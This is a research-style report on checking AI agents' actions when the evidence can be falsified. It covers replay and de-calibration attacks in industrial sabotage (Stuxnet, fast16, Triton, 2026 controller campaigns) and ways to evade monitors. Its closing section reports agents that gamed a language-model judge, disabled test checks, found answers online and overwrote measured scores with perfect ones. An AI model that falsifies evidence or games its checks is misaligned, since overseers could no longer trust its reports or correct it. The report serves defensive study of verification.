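# Checking an AI agent's actions when the evidence can be falsified

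## What a check after an action sees, and how its evidence can be falsified

An AI agent is a system built around a language model that can take actions as well as answer questions. It edits files, runs commands, fills in web forms and, in some laboratories, operates instruments. An action verifier is the person, program or model that judges, after an agent has acted, whether the intended result came about. Developers use these verdicts to compare agents and train new ones, so a verifier that passes failed work can distort both the comparisons and the training.

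Suppose a disk failure destroys a company's customer database. An agent with administrator rights on the server is asked to restore last night's backup, and it later reports that the restore is complete. A verifier, which is a separate program from a different supplier, then logs in to the server, confirms that the database file exists, requests the number of customer records, reads the restore tool's log and returns a pass. The verifier is independent of the agent, but all its evidence comes from a machine the agent administers, so the agent could have falsified it.

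Ground truth is what actually happened to the database, whatever the measurements indicate. The observation channel is everything between that event and the verifier, including the sensor, wiring, software, log and display. The verifier has access only to the channel's output.

### What verifiers look at today

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses the simplest definition of a verifier, a function that takes a goal and a recorded run (the agent's actions and the screenshots taken during them) and returns a score. *Veritas* (2026) adds the state of the environment before and after the run to the inputs, and lets the verifier return pass, fail or no verdict.

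Verifiers can miss even ordinary mistakes. Rosset and colleagues report that two earlier verifiers, WebVoyager and WebJudge, passed at least 45% and 22% of failed runs, while their own passes between 1% and 8%. One of its rules gives screenshots precedence over the agent's claims. But the people who supplied the correct answers judged the same recorded runs, so if a screenshot were false, they and the verifier could agree and both be wrong.

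A verifier can also gather its own evidence. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that starts after the agent has stopped and reads files, databases and the current screen on the machine the agent used. It separates "attested" evidence, such as a file read or a database query, from "asserted" evidence, such as the agent's message that it has finished, and never accepts an assertion alone as proof of success. It wrongly passed 7.7% of failed runs on phone tasks, 13.9% on desktop tasks and 5.4% on scientific tasks, compared with 15.4%, 27.9% and 24.8% for a model that judged only the observations supplied to it. The verifier also rejected about 80% of the agents' false reports of completion, but it left between 18% and 30% of runs undecided.

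That is real progress against agents that are mistaken or overconfident, but it helps less in the backup example. The server's record count would be labeled attested even though nobody has vouched for the server, because the label describes only the kind of reading. Sun and colleagues restrict the verifier to a fixed list of read commands, and the software compares fingerprints of the stored data before and after the inspection. These guards keep the verifier from disturbing the machine, but they don't protect against a machine that already returns false answers.

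### Following the channel

Factories and waterworks faced this problem long before AI agents did, and much of the vocabulary comes from them. An industrial control system is the set of computers, controllers, sensors and actuators that runs a physical process. Its basic unit is the control loop, which NIST, the US standards agency, describes in its 2023 guide to securing these systems. A sensor measures a physical property, such as water level, and sends the value to a controller. The controller compares it with a target, called the set point, and sends commands to actuators, which are the valves, pumps and motors that change the process. The controller is often a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer. Staff monitor and control the process through a human-machine interface (HMI). When the equipment is spread over many sites, a supervisory control and data acquisition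 (SCADA) system collects the readings in one control centre, and a data historian stores them. Dangerous processes may also have a safety instrumented system, often independent of the rest, whose own sensors and logic bring the plant to a safe state when a reading crosses a fixed limit.

The channel begins at the sensor. On the server, the sensor is whatever first turns a fact about the disk into data, such as the file listing or the database's own count. A sensor can be wrong by accident. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) mentions a laboratory sensor that reports a plausible number after a calibration fault. Someone can also falsify a reading deliberately by interfering with the sensor or with the small part of the world it measures. Every later stage will then work correctly but pass on the false value.

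Evidence can also be falsified in transmission. *Spoof Reporting Message*, an entry in the American non-profit MITRE's catalogue of attack techniques, covers adversaries who send false messages about the state of equipment. An attacker can do this without inventing any content, by replaying old, normal readings in place of current ones, as the Stuxnet malware did according to MITRE's *Manipulation of View* (2020). On the server, a replay would show last week's record count instead of the current one.

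A verifier often checks an action after it has happened and depends on a stored record. *Auditable Agents* (2026) distinguishes four levels of protection for such records. The lowest level has no protection. An append-only record prevents anyone from deleting or reordering entries. In a hash-chained record, mathematical fingerprints link the entries, so changing one entry breaks the links after it. An outsider can check a signed record without relying on the system that produced it. Only two of the existing approaches the paper surveys offer any tamper-evident or cryptographic protection.

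A signature protects a log entry only after it is written, so if the agent's software writes a false line into a signed log, the signature preserves the false line. *Hearsay* (2026) therefore proposes keeping a second account of the run where that software cannot write to it. This account records every request to the model, every reply, every process started and every file changed. Giving it to examiners did little to help them name the fault. In the main runs, the rate at which they named it changed by two points or less, and for one examiner in a further set of runs it fell by six. The two accounts need to be compared in a way that does not depend on a reader's judgement.

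Attestation is cryptographic evidence that a particular device or program produced a record and that nobody has altered it since. The "attested" label above has a looser meaning. Attestation can also help against replay. *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* (2026) considers an adversary who controls the agent's software and presents an old "good" state as current. The defence assumes that nobody has extracted the key from the security hardware, that the verifier appraises correctly and that its reference values are right. Even a genuine, fresh signature from the server would not show that what the server recorded was true.

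A program usually processes readings before a check reaches its verdict. It may add them up, convert their units, or compare a file's checksum (a short number computed from the file's contents) with the expected one. If that program runs on the agent's server, the result can be false even when the stored data is accurate.

The display comes after the calculation, and it can be falsified too. For a verifier that works from screenshots, the screenshot plays the same role. MITRE treats losing the view of a process and having a false view of it as separate harms. MITRE's *Loss of View* describes attacks on US water utilities in 2026 in which the adversary changed passwords on controllers and the utilities could no longer monitor equipment such as water towers. Staff can notice when they lose the view. If the display is manipulated, they may carry on and issue the harmful command themselves, because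 the process can be in a very different state from the one on the screen.

Zhu and Cai describe the verifier as an attack surface too. An agent may exploit a weak proxy for success, alter what is being evaluated, or select evidence that makes a wrong action look right. If the verifier runs on the agent's server, the agent may be able to replace it. A language model verifier running elsewhere still reads text from that server, and that text can contain instructions meant to redirect the model, an attack known as prompt injection.

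More readings do not necessarily help. The verifier of the backup had three (the listing, the count and the log), and one administrator could have falsified them all. This would be a common-mode failure, in which one cause makes several supposedly independent checks wrong in the same way. NIST notes that SCADA systems usually have significant redundancy, but that it may not be enough to counter a malicious attack. An attacker has good reason to make the false readings agree, which rarely happens when parts fail at random.

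### When a good and a bad state look alike

Suppose the server can be in one of two states. In the good state the database is back. In the bad state it is not, but the listing, the count and the log come out exactly as they would have done if it were. Write *O* for what the verifier observes in a given state and *V* for the verdict it returns on that observation:

*O*(good) = *O*(bad) implies *V*(*O*(good)) = *V*(*O*(bad)).

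A better model, or a panel of ten, still cannot tell the two cases apart, because it receives the same input in both. Randomizing the verdict does not help either. If the verifier passes this observation with probability *p* and fails it otherwise, it wrongly passes the bad state with probability *p* and wrongly fails the good one with probability 1 − *p*. The two error rates sum to 1, so lowering one raises the other. The verifier can abstain, but then it must abstain equally often on genuine restores that produce the same observation.

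In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) prove a version of this for an agent deciding whether to act. For example, an email might ask for a travel refund and state that the department head has approved it. If the agent cannot distinguish a true claim from a forged one, it must act with the same probability in both cases. At least one of the two errors, refusing a true claim or acting on a forged one, then has a probability of one half or more. The proof relies only on the observations being identical, so the same reasoning applies to a verdict after the action. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian state two limits that make the theorem weaker than the title: indistinguishable cases need not exist in every deployment, and further verification can remove the ambiguity.

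For the backup, the company could make another observation that would differ between the two states. For example, a second machine that the agent does not administer could open the restored database and look up customers whose details the company holds elsewhere. Alternatively, the company could accept the error and find out how large it is. If one restore in a hundred fails in this invisible way, a verifier that passes them all is wrong about 1% of the time, which may be acceptable for a test server but not for a hospital. That figure holds only if the failures are accidental, because an agent that falsifies evidence can choose when to do so. The false-positive rates reported for today's verifiers come from agents doing ordinary benchmark tasks, so they are a poor guide to how often such an agent would succeed.

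Checking is still useful, because the argument applies only to states that look identical through a particular channel, and most failures are easier to detect. For example, a restore tool that crashes halfway may well leave a short file and an error in its log. Every observation outside the agent's control can also rule out some bad states that would otherwise pass for good, and the agent may lack the access, skill or time to produce one of those that remain.

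### Measurement tampering and its neighbours

Measurement tampering means altering the measurements of an outcome to make it look achieved when it was not. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) uses the term more narrowly, for cases where an AI deliberately tampers with several measurements at once and the measurements are robust enough that they would not all fail together by chance.

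An agent can make a false report without altering the evidence. In a case from *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026), an agent claims to have switched on a computer's "Do Not Disturb" mode, but the screenshot doesn't show whether the switch is on. The verifier inspects the desktop and finds a notification still there, which prompts it to check further and fail the run. Inspection is enough to catch the false report because the evidence is intact.

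A wrong answer can also pass a check when every measurement is accurate. *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting AI systems that earn high scores illegitimately, calls this evaluation gaming, meaning that the output passes an automated check without being a genuine solution. Suppose the agent put an empty database with the right name on the server, and the verifier checked only the name. The verifier would read the name correctly but miss that the database was empty. A stricter check, such as a count of the records, would catch this unless the agent had falsified the count.

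Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning, in which a numerical reward strengthens the behaviour that produced it. *RH-Detect* defines reward tampering as directly modifying the mechanism that computes the reward or the verification signal, for instance by overwriting a grading function so that it always returns a pass. An agent in everyday use is not being trained, so it has no reward to alter, but it can still tamper with measurements.

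Measurement tampering overlaps with reward tampering and specification gaming. Roger and colleagues count it as measurement tampering when a coding model forces its unit tests, the small programs that check its code, to pass, which is very close to the grading-function example of reward tampering. Their glossary allows measurement tampering to fall under either of two headings, depending on how the developers wrote the reward down. If the rule gave a point for a server that looks restored, falsified readings exploit a badly written rule, which is known as specification gaming. If it gave a point for a server that *is* restored, they corrupt the input to the reward. A commentator on the benchmark objected that this leaves the difference between measurement tampering and specification gaming unclear. That is a fair objection to the classification, but someone designing a verifier can just ask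 whether the readings were accurate, because applying a stricter test to false readings may only give the same wrong verdict with more confidence.

### Four views on how to resist

Researchers and engineers have taken four broad approaches to falsified evidence. The first compares the readings with a model of how the process must behave and treats a large residual, the gap between a reading and its predicted value, as a warning. The second keeps enough measurements out of the agent's reach, for example by using a separate communications route of the kind that MITRE recommends for validating data from the main one. The third looks for signs of tampering in the agent's own knowledge, because an AI that has falsified the evidence may carry some internal trace of having done so. The fourth makes safety independent of the readings, as a pressure relief valve does by opening at a fixed pressure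 whatever the display shows. Advocates of these approaches disagree about how far a tamperer who knows the checks can still defeat them, and about whether an office server follows any rules as dependable as the physical laws that govern water in a tank.

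## Industrial sabotage that falsified readings, alarms or calculations

Attackers have deceived the people and machines that monitor industrial processes, even though physical systems such as water in a tank follow dependable laws. Few cases are public, but four have accounts detailed enough to compare what the attackers falsified, who or what relied on it, which independent evidence remained, and how the sabotage was discovered. People planned all four, but in Stuxnet and fast16 software carried out the deception on its own once it was in place, which put the staff in much the same position as someone checking an AI agent's actions.

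### Stuxnet

Stuxnet is malware that targeted the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium at Natanz. A gas centrifuge separates uranium isotopes by spinning uranium gas at very high speed, and its weak point is the rotor. In *To Kill a Centrifuge*, the control-system consultant Ralph Langner (2013) combined a study of the code with photographs and film from inside the plant. He describes two attack routines that shared a purpose but little else. One raised the gas pressure in the centrifuges, and the other changed the speed of the rotors. They also concealed the damage in different ways.

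The centrifuges were an obsolete design that broke often. Iran's engineers accepted this and built a protection system that kept the plant running when they did. When vibration indicated a problem with a centrifuge, valves cut it off from the shared piping and the others kept running. Cutting off several centrifuges in one group raised the gas pressure in the rest, so every group also had a pressure sensor and an exhaust valve to release excess gas.

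The pressure attack targeted this protection system. In 2007 someone submitted a sample of the code to VirusTotal, a website that runs suspicious files through many antivirus programs, but no antivirus company understood it at the time. Inside the controller, the malicious code sat between the electrical signals and the plant's own program. It normally passed the signals through, but when the attack began, it recorded 21 seconds of sensor values and replayed them in a loop until the attack ended. The plant's program kept running on the recorded values, and its commands no longer had any effect on the valves.

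The control room got its values from the same controller, so its screens and any software alarms would have received the same 21 seconds of recorded readings. The readings were falsified before they reached the operators, the alarms or the program controlling the process, so a second operator or a more sophisticated alarm would also have received the recording.

Each exhaust valve had its own pressure controller, which read the sensor directly and so did not depend on the replayed values. The controller was supposed to open the valve when the pressure rose too far, but the attack only works if the valve stays shut. Langner assumes, with "some uncertainty left", that the attackers de-calibrated the pressure sensors. Calibration is the rule for converting a sensor's electrical signal into a pressure. If somebody overwrites that rule, the computed pressure can look normal however high the real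 pressure is, even though the signal is correct. He reasons that the sensors where gas enters and leaves the plant's centrifuge groups had to be de-calibrated too, because they would otherwise have shown abnormal pressures and set off an alarm.

The replay is in the code, so it counts as established. The de-calibration is an inference about how the rest of the attack must have worked. If Langner is right, the plant's sensors did not give independent evidence, even though they were separate and had separate controllers, because the main controller could rewrite the calibration of all of them. They were also the same products running the same logic, so one method worked on every one. This is the same common-mode failure as in the backup example.

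Accurate readings existed during the attack. The malicious code monitored the state of the centrifuges, most likely through their vibration sensors, and Langner takes this as a sign that the attackers wanted to avoid a catastrophe. The other independent evidence was broken rotors, but Natanz had always had breakages, so a run of them was less likely to start an inquiry there than at most plants. The screens showed each cut-off centrifuge as a grey dot, and grey dots are visible in official press photographs of a presidential visit in 2008. Langner infers that the attackers meant to strain the rotors so that they would fail early, though not necessarily during the attack. If hundreds had failed together, engineers could have worked out the cause fairly easily from the remains. Unfalsified evidence about outcomes can therefore be weak if failures are already common and the damage appears late.

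In 2009 the attackers turned to the rotor speeds, using a much cruder method than in their earlier attack on pressure. The later version of Stuxnet suspended the plant's own program. In one run it drove the rotors well above their normal speed, and in another it slowed them almost to a stop and brought them back up. Only the pressure attack recorded normal readings and played them back. The smaller controllers that ran the centrifuge drives could not have supported that technique. Most accounts say the later version used it too, which Langner calls the most common technical misconception about the malware.

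Any display of the rotor speeds would still have looked normal. Supervisory software reads the speeds from the controller's memory, which the plant's program has to keep refreshing with new values from the drives. While the program was suspended, the old values stayed there. Rotor speed at Natanz is constant in normal operation, so staff would have expected an unchanging number. Pressure varies and operators watch it more closely, which may be why the earlier attack needed a recording. Langner could not find a display of rotor speeds in the pictures of the control rooms, so possibly nobody was watching them, though there may have been a display elsewhere in the plant.

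In the pressure attack, the malware supplied false evidence. In the speed attack, the numbers in the memory were old, but each had been true when the plant's program wrote it, so a search for altered readings would have found none. When a quantity should stay constant, you can't tell from its value whether a reading is current, so a check needs separate proof of when the reading was made.

The speed attack also left far more independent evidence. Langner remarks that staff could have heard it, because a hall with 164 or more centrifuges slowing almost to a stop and speeding up again would have sounded noticeably different, at least to experienced staff who had taken off their protective headsets. Engineers using ordinary diagnostic tools would eventually have discovered that the controller's program was stopping for up to an hour at a time. If the plant used the supervisory software that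 Stuxnet was built to infect, those computers also sent the controllers regular requests that no legitimate system would make, and in Langner's laboratory this traffic was impossible to miss. The protection system still worked and would have kept isolating broken rotors, leaving the operators to wonder why so many were failing. None of this evidence depended on the falsified readings, but those readings gave staff no reason to look for it.

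VirusBlokAda, a little-known Belarusian antivirus company, found Stuxnet in 2010. The 2009 version could spread by itself between Windows computers, using previously unknown flaws and stolen certificates, which made it conspicuous even to people who knew nothing about centrifuges. The file still contained the code for the earlier version's pressure attack, although that code no longer ran. Langner thinks the earlier version might never have been discovered without this leftover code. A former member of Iran's computer emergency team told him that the team did no testing of its own in 2010 and followed the outsiders' findings.

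Langner could not establish what Stuxnet did to the plant. Nobody had published how many controllers it infected, and he concedes that the problems visible in inspectors' reports from 2009 could have had another cause. He argues persuasively that the attackers wanted to confuse engineers and wear out equipment slowly rather than destroy it outright, but he inferred this from the design of the code.

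### fast16

The sabotage tool fast16 falsified calculations but did not tamper with sensors or displays. Its components date from 2005, and it became public only in April 2026. The main account is *fast16* (2026) by SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne.

The core of the tool was a driver, a program that runs deep inside the operating system. It used about a hundred rules to alter certain high-precision engineering programs as the computer loaded them into memory. Most of the rules made fairly ordinary changes to how a program ran, but one inserted extra arithmetic that rescaled numbers inside the calculation. An engineer could enter the right data into the right program and get a wrong answer, and anyone who used that answer to make a decision was relying on a falsified calculation. SentinelLABS describes the errors as small and systematic, the kind that could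 slow a research programme or weaken an engineered system over time.

People usually check a doubtful calculation by running it again on another computer, and SentinelLABS says a separate system would have exposed the sabotage. The makers of fast16 seem to have expected this check. The tool copied itself to other machines on the network that had weak or default administrator passwords, and it could install the same driver there. Repeating the calculation on a machine with that driver would have given the same false result.

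Repeating a calculation on a second machine misses the sabotage if that machine is also infected, because it makes the same error. The probability of this, given that the first machine is infected, depends on what the two machines share. If the second is at another site with different administrators, the probability may be close to the tiny fraction of all computers that carry the tool. If they share a network and passwords, it could be close to 1, and then agreement among four machines is hardly better evidence than the answer from one.

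Before installing itself, the tool checked for a list of security products and normally stopped if it found one, which SentinelLABS interprets as a way to avoid monitored environments. A computer running one of those products might therefore have kept giving correct answers while others on the same network gave wrong ones. An engineer who noticed that two computers' results differed would probably have suspected a setting or a software version, since hardly anyone in 2005 would have thought of sabotage.

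As far as is publicly known, no such disagreement exposed fast16. Somebody had uploaded the main file to VirusTotal almost a decade before the disclosure, and in 2026 only one antivirus engine there flagged it, with limited confidence. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked material from the US National Security Agency (NSA), including a list of drivers that the agency's operators might find on a target's computer. The entry for fast16 read "Nothing to see here – carry on". SentinelLABS found the file while searching for the earliest advanced malware with a built-in engine for the scripting language Lua. A file path left inside it contained the name "fast16", which matched the entry in the leak.

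SentinelLABS writes that sabotage of this kind was "fully developed and deployed" by the mid-2000s, although it has not identified all the programs that fast16 was built to alter and names no victim. The code clearly shows that the sabotage tool was developed. The best public evidence that it was deployed is the leaked list, since there would be little reason to warn operators about a driver they could never encounter, but this is much weaker evidence than a documented false result. The tool's origin is even less certain. Paganini (2026), in *Fast16*, writes that the evidence suggests American authorship, but an instruction to leave a driver alone would also fit a tool that belonged to an ally.

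The claim that fast16 came at least five years before Stuxnet holds if one counts to Stuxnet's discovery in 2010. But a Stuxnet sample reached VirusTotal in 2007, which reduces the gap to about two years, and the two tools may well have been in use during the same period.

### Triton

A plant's safety instrumented system can shut down a dangerous process by itself, so this check should still work when false readings on the screens deceive the operators. In 2017, attackers targeted one of these systems directly.

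The security company Dragos published the earliest of these accounts, *TRISIS Malware* (2017), about malware that most others call Triton. Dragos says its team discovered the malware in mid-November 2017, deployed against at least one victim in the Middle East. It let an attacker replace the logic of Triconex safety controllers without exploiting any inherent flaw in the product. MITRE's *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022) dates the attack itself to August 2017.

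In these accounts, the attackers changed, or tried to change, the rule that turns a reading into a shutdown. None of the accounts describes a false reading. With the rule changed, the system may do nothing even when a sensor correctly reports a dangerous pressure. This is like replacing the verifier in the backup example and leaving the evidence alone. The plant's staff still relied on the safety controllers, and a controller that no longer responds to danger looks the same as one that has found nothing wrong.

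Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure* reports the findings of Mandiant, the investigation team of the security company FireEye. The attackers gained remote access to the workstation that engineers used to program the safety controllers. While the attackers were reprogramming the controllers, some went into a failed safe state and automatically shut down the process, which brought the attack to light. Mandiant traced the shutdown to a check on the application code held by redundant parts of the controller.

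Redundancy worked here, though it apparently did not at Natanz. The controller compared its copies with each other and stopped the plant when something was wrong. That design protects against faulty components, and here it also caught sabotage that contained a fault. But comparing copies can only reveal a change that leaves them different, so we can infer little from this episode about how the system would have coped with more careful attackers. Langner had written four years earlier that the redundancy and fault tolerance of safety systems "were never designed to withstand a cyber attack".

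The purpose of the attack can only be inferred. The legal analysis *Cyber Attack Highlights Risks to Industrial Control Systems* reports that FireEye had only "moderate confidence" in its assessment of what the attacker was developing. According to an analysis from SANS, a security training organisation, an attacker could tighten a safety controller's limits to force an unnecessary shutdown, or disable the controller to prevent a shutdown during a real emergency. The second would be far more dangerous. The plant shut down before anything else happened, so the public facts don't establish which one the attacker intended.

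### The 2026 campaign against American controllers

The attacks of 2026 combined false displays with missing alarms. The main public source is *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), an advisory by the FBI, CISA (the US government's cybersecurity agency) and other US agencies. They published the advisory, numbered AA26-097A, on 7 April and expanded it considerably on 22 July.

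According to the agencies, a group affiliated with Iran had been disrupting programmable logic controllers in water and energy utilities and in local government since at least March. The attackers used the manufacturers' own programming software to reach controllers connected to the internet. They copied the project files, which hold a controller's program and settings, and then changed or deleted parts of the logic. They also altered the data on operators' displays. Some changes disabled critical shutdown and alarm logic, so equipment could enter an unsafe condition without any alert to the operators.

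Staff treat a silent alarm as evidence that conditions are normal. In the notation of the backup example, a working alarm makes *O*(good) and *O*(bad) different, and an attacker who disables it makes them the same again without having to falsify any numbers. If the display is also false, the operator sees normal readings and hears no alarm, and both seem to confirm that nothing is wrong.

The July update describes one American victim in slightly more detail. The attackers loaded a project file that kept the logic the plant needed for its normal work, but added instructions that overrode the ones keeping the plant within safe limits. This is harder to notice than a controller that stops, because the equipment would keep working and the missing protection would matter only if the plant started to move outside those limits.

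The remaining independent evidence was the program itself. The agencies tell operators to compare the logic running on each controller with logic they know to be sound, and to make sure that a backup is clean before restoring it. (They also give advice on a physical switch that prevents remote changes, a safeguard that doesn't depend on readings.) Comparing programs doesn't rely on the display, but it does require a reference copy that the attackers could not reach, and someone has to actually make the comparison. An earlier campaign suggests that operators can take a long time to do so. From November 2023, a group known as CyberAv3ngers, which the agencies link to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, compromised at least 75 devices and replaced their valid logic with its own. The agencies write that this malicious code "continues to be observed to date".

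The agencies learned of the 2026 disruptions by working with the affected organisations. They do not explain how staff first noticed that anything was wrong, which is the detail that would most help someone designing checks. They report that displays and alarms were manipulated, but do not publish what any false display showed, how long it stayed up, or whether an operator acted on it, so outsiders cannot reconstruct an incident the way Langner did for Natanz. The agencies assess that the disruptions were connected to Iran, and describe the escalation only as a likely response to the hostilities between Iran, the United States and Israel.

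A wave of attacks on water utilities later that summer drew more attention and is easy to confuse with the manipulation of displays. WaterISAC's *CISA Issues Alert Urging Water and Wastewater Utilities to Protect OT* (2026) summarises a 30 July alert in which CISA described attackers who locked operators out and disconnected controllers from their networks. Some utilities issued boil-water notices, and some had to run their plants by hand for a sustained period. SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) reports that CISA later counted more than 100 internet-exposed systems in the water sector that attackers had targeted in July.

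That figure is not a count of falsified readings, since a lockout stops operators from seeing readings but does not falsify them. Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *Hackers Target Water Systems in at Least Seven States* records coordinated attacks on more than 30 community systems in Minnesota, which investigators had not publicly attributed to anyone. Officials reported no evidence that the attacks had made drinking water less safe.

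The lockouts do show the value of independent evidence when operators lose their screens. In its own notice of the same day, *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), the FBI reported loss of pressure and flooding. It found that the extent of the damage depended on factors including whether the controller ran the equipment or only monitored it, and whether the utility could switch to manual operation. A worker who can go to the pump can check its state and operate it by hand without relying on the controller. That worker would be just as useful if the display were false, but only if something prompted the visit.

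In August the agencies issued another notice, FBI's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), about Siemens controllers. Greig (2026), in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*, reports that unidentified attackers were using AI-generated scripts disguised as legitimate monitoring tools. The agencies described this activity as reconnaissance and the development of capabilities. It suggests where such attacks may be heading, but it is not evidence that anyone had yet used AI to falsify a reading at a plant. The disguise could help the scripts go unnoticed, because plants use monitoring tools to see their own equipment and staff expect those tools to connect to controllers all the time.

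The most recent account is *The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting* (2026), published on 30 November by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Working with Siemens, Unit 42 traces how CyberAv3ngers moved from visibly defacing operator screens to manipulating safety controls at water and energy organisations in the United States and Britain. *Iran-linked hackers renew targeting of water, energy utilities* (Geller, 2026) presents this as a new and more destructive campaign.

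Unit 42 cites CISA for the finding that attackers rewrote safety logic, according to IntelFusions' *CyberAv3ngers pre-positioned servers to hit water PLCs* (2026), so the two reports rest on the same investigation and are not independent confirmation. Unit 42 adds that the attackers had prepared for 18 months by assembling and rotating rented servers equipped with commercial engineering software. It also names CyberAv3ngers more firmly than the joint advisory does. The agencies attribute the 2026 activity to Iranian-affiliated actors and mention CyberAv3ngers in connection with similar, earlier attacks.

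According to IntelFusions, the attackers needed no custom malware, and their connections could have looked like authorised engineering work. This supports part of what Langner argued in 2013. He thought only a state could have done the intelligence gathering and testing needed to build Stuxnet, but that later attackers could manage with much less if they chose common equipment and accepted cruder results. The utilities attacked in 2026 had made their controllers reachable from the internet, so the attackers did not have to smuggle anything into a guarded site, as Stuxnet's attackers did to reach the enrichment plant.

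### A small and skewed record

Of these accounts, only Langner's analysis of the pressure attack shows step by step how recorded readings misled a plant's own control logic. The fast16 code has been found, but no victim is known. Triton's victim is known, but no false reading from that attack has been published. In the 2026 campaign, the agencies confirm that displays were falsified but don't describe any specific case. These accounts are not enough to estimate how often industrial evidence is falsified or what share of attempts succeed.

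The record is also skewed towards attacks that were discovered. The early Stuxnet sample was in a public archive, available to every antivirus company, for at least three years before anyone understood it, and fast16 was there for nearly ten. If an attack's code never reached such an archive and its damage passed for ordinary wear, the attack would not be on the list.

There is no public account of anyone noticing a false reading in any of the four cases. An antivirus firm found Stuxnet because of the way it spread, researchers found fast16 by looking for old scripting engines, and a plant shutdown revealed Triton. There is no sign that these plants had a system designed to check readings against the behaviour of the process, so the cases do not prove that such checks are useless. Evidence for them therefore has to come mainly from experiments.

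There may be few cases because a thorough deception is hard work. Langner concludes that Stuxnet's builders must have tested it on a working group of centrifuges with real uranium gas. Even then, a change in the number of centrifuges at Natanz would have made the pressure attack useless, and Iran did make such changes over time. An outsider has to learn how a plant is measured before falsifying the measurements convincingly. An AI agent with administrator rights on a server has much less to learn, because it can usually read the logs, tests and monitoring scripts as part of its ordinary work.

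## AI agents that interfered with their own tests and measurements

AI agents have altered tests, scores and data labels, mostly during evaluations and training runs. Developers and independent testers usually call this cheating or reward hacking, but they use the same terms for behaviour that leaves every measurement accurate. For example, an agent that finds a published answer online has cheated, though a verifier is right to mark the answer correct. Anyone using published rates to estimate the risk of falsified evidence therefore needs to separate the two kinds of behaviour first.

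### A judge that an agent learned to mislead

A team at Meta built an accurate verifier and then saw an agent learn to get past it. *ARE* (2025), from Meta Superintelligence Labs, describes a platform for simulated environments. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark built on that platform, with 1,120 tasks on a simulated smartphone.

For each task, annotators listed the smallest set of changes that would solve it, such as sending one email and moving one calendar entry. The verifier ignores actions that only read data and tries to match each listed change to one the agent made. Some details must match exactly, such as which email the agent replied to. Where wording can vary, a language model compares the agent's message with the annotators' version. The verifier also checks the order of the actions and, in tasks with deadlines, their timing.

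The team labelled 450 runs by hand. The verifier agreed with 98% of the labels, compared with 72% for a plain judge that used the same language model and received the agent's actions and all the criteria in one prompt. About 1% of the runs the verifier passed were failures, compared with 47% of those the plain judge passed. With either of two other models in the verifier, agreement fell only to 96%.

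Those runs came from ordinary agents. When the team used an early version of the verifier as the reward in reinforcement learning, the agent learned to send messages full of code-like text with no useful answer, and the judge passed them. This happened in search tasks, where the agent reads many records but makes only one change, its final message to the user, so the verdict depended almost entirely on a language model's opinion of one piece of free text. Other tasks usually require several changes, and some details have to match exactly.

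The phone's records stayed accurate, and the verifier received the message exactly as the agent sent it, so moving the verifier to a separate machine would not have helped.

The fix was an extra check, the same for every task, in which a language model judged whether the message looked like a sensible reply at all. This stopped the behaviour in follow-up experiments. But the new check also relies on a model's judgement of free text, so an agent that is more capable or trained for longer might find a weakness in it too.

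The 0.98 agreement gave so little warning because it measures how often the verifier is right about the outputs that ordinary agents produce, and training changes which outputs the agent produces. Suppose one message in a thousand is a strange kind that always passes, while honest attempts pass 20% of the time. A sample of 450 runs would contain no strange message about 64% of the time, so the flaw could easily go unnoticed. Now suppose each round of training keeps only the runs that passed, and the next version of the agent repeats the surviving strategies in the same proportions. Relative to honest attempts, the strange messages become five times as common in every round, and after five rounds they make up about 76% of the output. Real reinforcement learning is more complicated, but it has the same tendency.

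The team had also tested the verifier by altering correct solutions in known ways and checking that it returned the right verdicts. Froger and colleagues acknowledge that such tests "only catch anticipated behaviors".

### Altered tests and scores

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, used language models to search its past evaluation records for cheating. In a 2025 account of the search, Hamin and Edelman define evaluation cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluators built it, in a way that undermines the measurement. The definition does not depend on intent. They distinguish solution contamination, where a model gets improper access to the answer, from grader gaming, where it exploits a weakness in the automated scoring.

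On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, models succeeded by finding answers online in at least 0.3% of the records. On SWE-bench Verified, where models fix bugs in real software, they succeeded by looking up later versions of the code in at least 0.1% of the records and by disabling checks in the tests in 0.2%. The highest rate, 4.8%, was on CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, where models crashed a server without using the security flaw that the task specified.

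Only the 0.2% is measurement tampering, because the model altered the instrument that produced its score only in that 0.2%. The server in CVE-Bench really did crash, and the scoring program correctly registered the crash.

Agents have far more opportunity to alter a measurement when they can rewrite the scoring software. A self-improving agent repeatedly edits its own harness, the program around the language model that runs tasks, calls tools, stores memory and often computes scores. The system tests each edited version and builds on those that score well. Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) examined how often such edits compromise the results in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*.

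They classify each bad edit along two axes. One is the job of the affected code, which may run a version of the agent, evaluate it, choose which version to keep, record results, or pass material on to later versions. The other is which of seven obligations the edit breaks: measuring what the score claims to measure, recording results faithfully, following the set procedure, staying within permissions, leaving protected files intact, crediting results to the right source, and omitting nothing required. In their leading example, two lines in an otherwise harmless change overwrite the measured accuracy with a perfect score before the program saves it. This counts as a failure to record results faithfully, because the agent took the test normally and only the stored result is false.

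Real edits aren't labeled as tampering or harmless, so Wang and colleagues first made a test set with known answers. They had a language model insert pairs of edits into recorded changes from three self-improving systems. Both edits in a pair had the same location and apparent purpose, but only one broke an obligation. When auditing models had to find the tampered lines unaided, the one that found the most caught 86.7% of them and wrongly flagged 9.3% of the harmless edits. For the real runs, they chose a much cheaper model, which had caught 74.9% and wrongly flagged 6.3%.

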